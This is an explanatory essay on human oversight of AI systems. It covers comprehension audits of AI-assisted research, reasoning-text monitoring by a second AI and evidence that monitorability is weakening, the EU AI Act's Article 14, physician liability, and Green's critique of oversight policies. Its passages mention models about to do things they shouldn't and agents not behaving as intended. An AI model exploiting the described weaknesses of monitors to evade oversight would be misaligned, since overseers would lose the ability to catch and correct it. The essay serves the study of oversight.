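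A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail, and one critical gap is enough to fail. After a failure, the company must stop developing the audited work and hold back every system that depends on it, including systems for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A team that doesn't turn up in time faces the same restrictions, and an appeal doesn't normally lift them. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals aren't penalized, because fear of a penalty would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

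If a share f of all projects would fail, n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. Random auditing is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding one particular misunderstood experiment. If a single project among a thousand contained a fatal gap in understanding, 17 random audits would include it 1.7% of the time. Auditors can improve on this by choosing important or suspicious projects.

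The proposed marking scheme doesn't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension, so a team could explain every line of an experiment, misjudge what it shows about the next model, and pass. Audits would therefore help most with unread work and with arguments that nobody can follow. If a team couldn't follow its own agents' argument, it would fail, and the company would have to set aside the result even if it was correct, which would be hard to accept for a company in a race with others.

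No company has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time. It would measure how often two auditors reach the same judgement and what the process costs, without stopping any work. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood everything or the auditors asked the wrong questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators deep access, but neither has agreed to let them test what its staff understand.

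### Visible reasoning as an aid to oversight

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. People reading this text have often seen that a model was about to do something it shouldn't, though the text isn't a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Companies now commonly have a second AI system read it and raise an alarm if it finds a problem. The text is valuable for oversight because it provides evidence about the model's process as well as its result. Carlsmith thinks people lack evidence about the process when they judge a model's work.

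That evidence is becoming less reliable. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute used 25 interviews with experts to set out how oversight might weaken as models improve (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). The institute then tracked the properties that oversight relies on in its pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) adds that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, which makes it more important to catch them when they don't.

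These results describe a trend and don't mean that monitoring has stopped working. They somewhat weaken Leike's reply, which depends on people being able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing. If the visible reasoning becomes less informative, reviewers will have to rely more on the finished work, which is where reviewers did worst in the experiments.

### Rules that assume a competent checker

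The EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). This category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, as well as some regulated products. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

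These obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. They will apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and vehicles, they will apply from 2 August 2028, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains.

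The EU AI Act's drafters were right to worry about automation bias, but awareness of it seems to be weak protection, since even physicians trained to evaluate AI output followed planted errors. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers accept, so a company could give its staff a clear interface, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without finding out whether they catch any errors.

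The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If each person would accept 40% of false matches, both would accept the same false match 16% of the time if their errors were independent, and about 26% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.4. Even 26% is an improvement on one person, and the improvement is larger if the two don't see each other's answers.

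In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, took a simpler approach in an April 2024 policy. Ashoo quotes its statement that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. Even when a doctor cannot explain how a system reached its recommendation, the policy requires the doctor to interpret the recommendation and justify the decision. A cardiologist who starts a patient on steroids because an AI system diagnosed Still's disease would therefore answer for the result, even without the knowledge to confirm the diagnosis.

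Responsibility can make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But being careful doesn't give people knowledge they lack, and higher stakes didn't help junior clinicians spot invented statements. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

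### Green's critique and the replies to it

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and made the general case against such rules. Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, having a human overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable, so governments adopt tools they would otherwise have had to fix or reject. Green proposed that an agency should have to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the system goes into use.

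The experiments since 2022 mostly support Green's view of what people can do. They also show that reviewers can do harm by rejecting right answers, a risk that simply requiring a reviewer does not address. However, Green was writing about government algorithms, and the second objection applies less to Article 14 than to many of the surveyed policies, because Article 14 makes oversight one of several requirements and aims it particularly at risks that remain after the others have been applied.

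Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) offer a more constructive reply, arguing that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to intervene, adequate access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions and the right intentions. The AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the website *EU AI Act human oversight*. When a system's knowledge exceeds its overseer's, access to the facts is the hardest of these conditions to meet, and appointing a qualified overseer can't guarantee it.

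People can also be useful overseers without being able to judge every answer. They can hear an appeal from someone the system has treated unfairly, notice that the wrong patient's record is open, or stop a system that is plainly failing. Removing people would lose these safeguards. Green's argument better supports a rule that specifies which errors the human is there to catch and requires evidence that people catch them.

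A hospital could collect that evidence by planting known errors among an AI system's recommendations and counting how many its doctors accept, with safeguards to keep the errors from reaching patients. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test for safety research. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. The test would give a false acceptance rate for the kinds of error the first team thought of, but the rate for other kinds could be higher.
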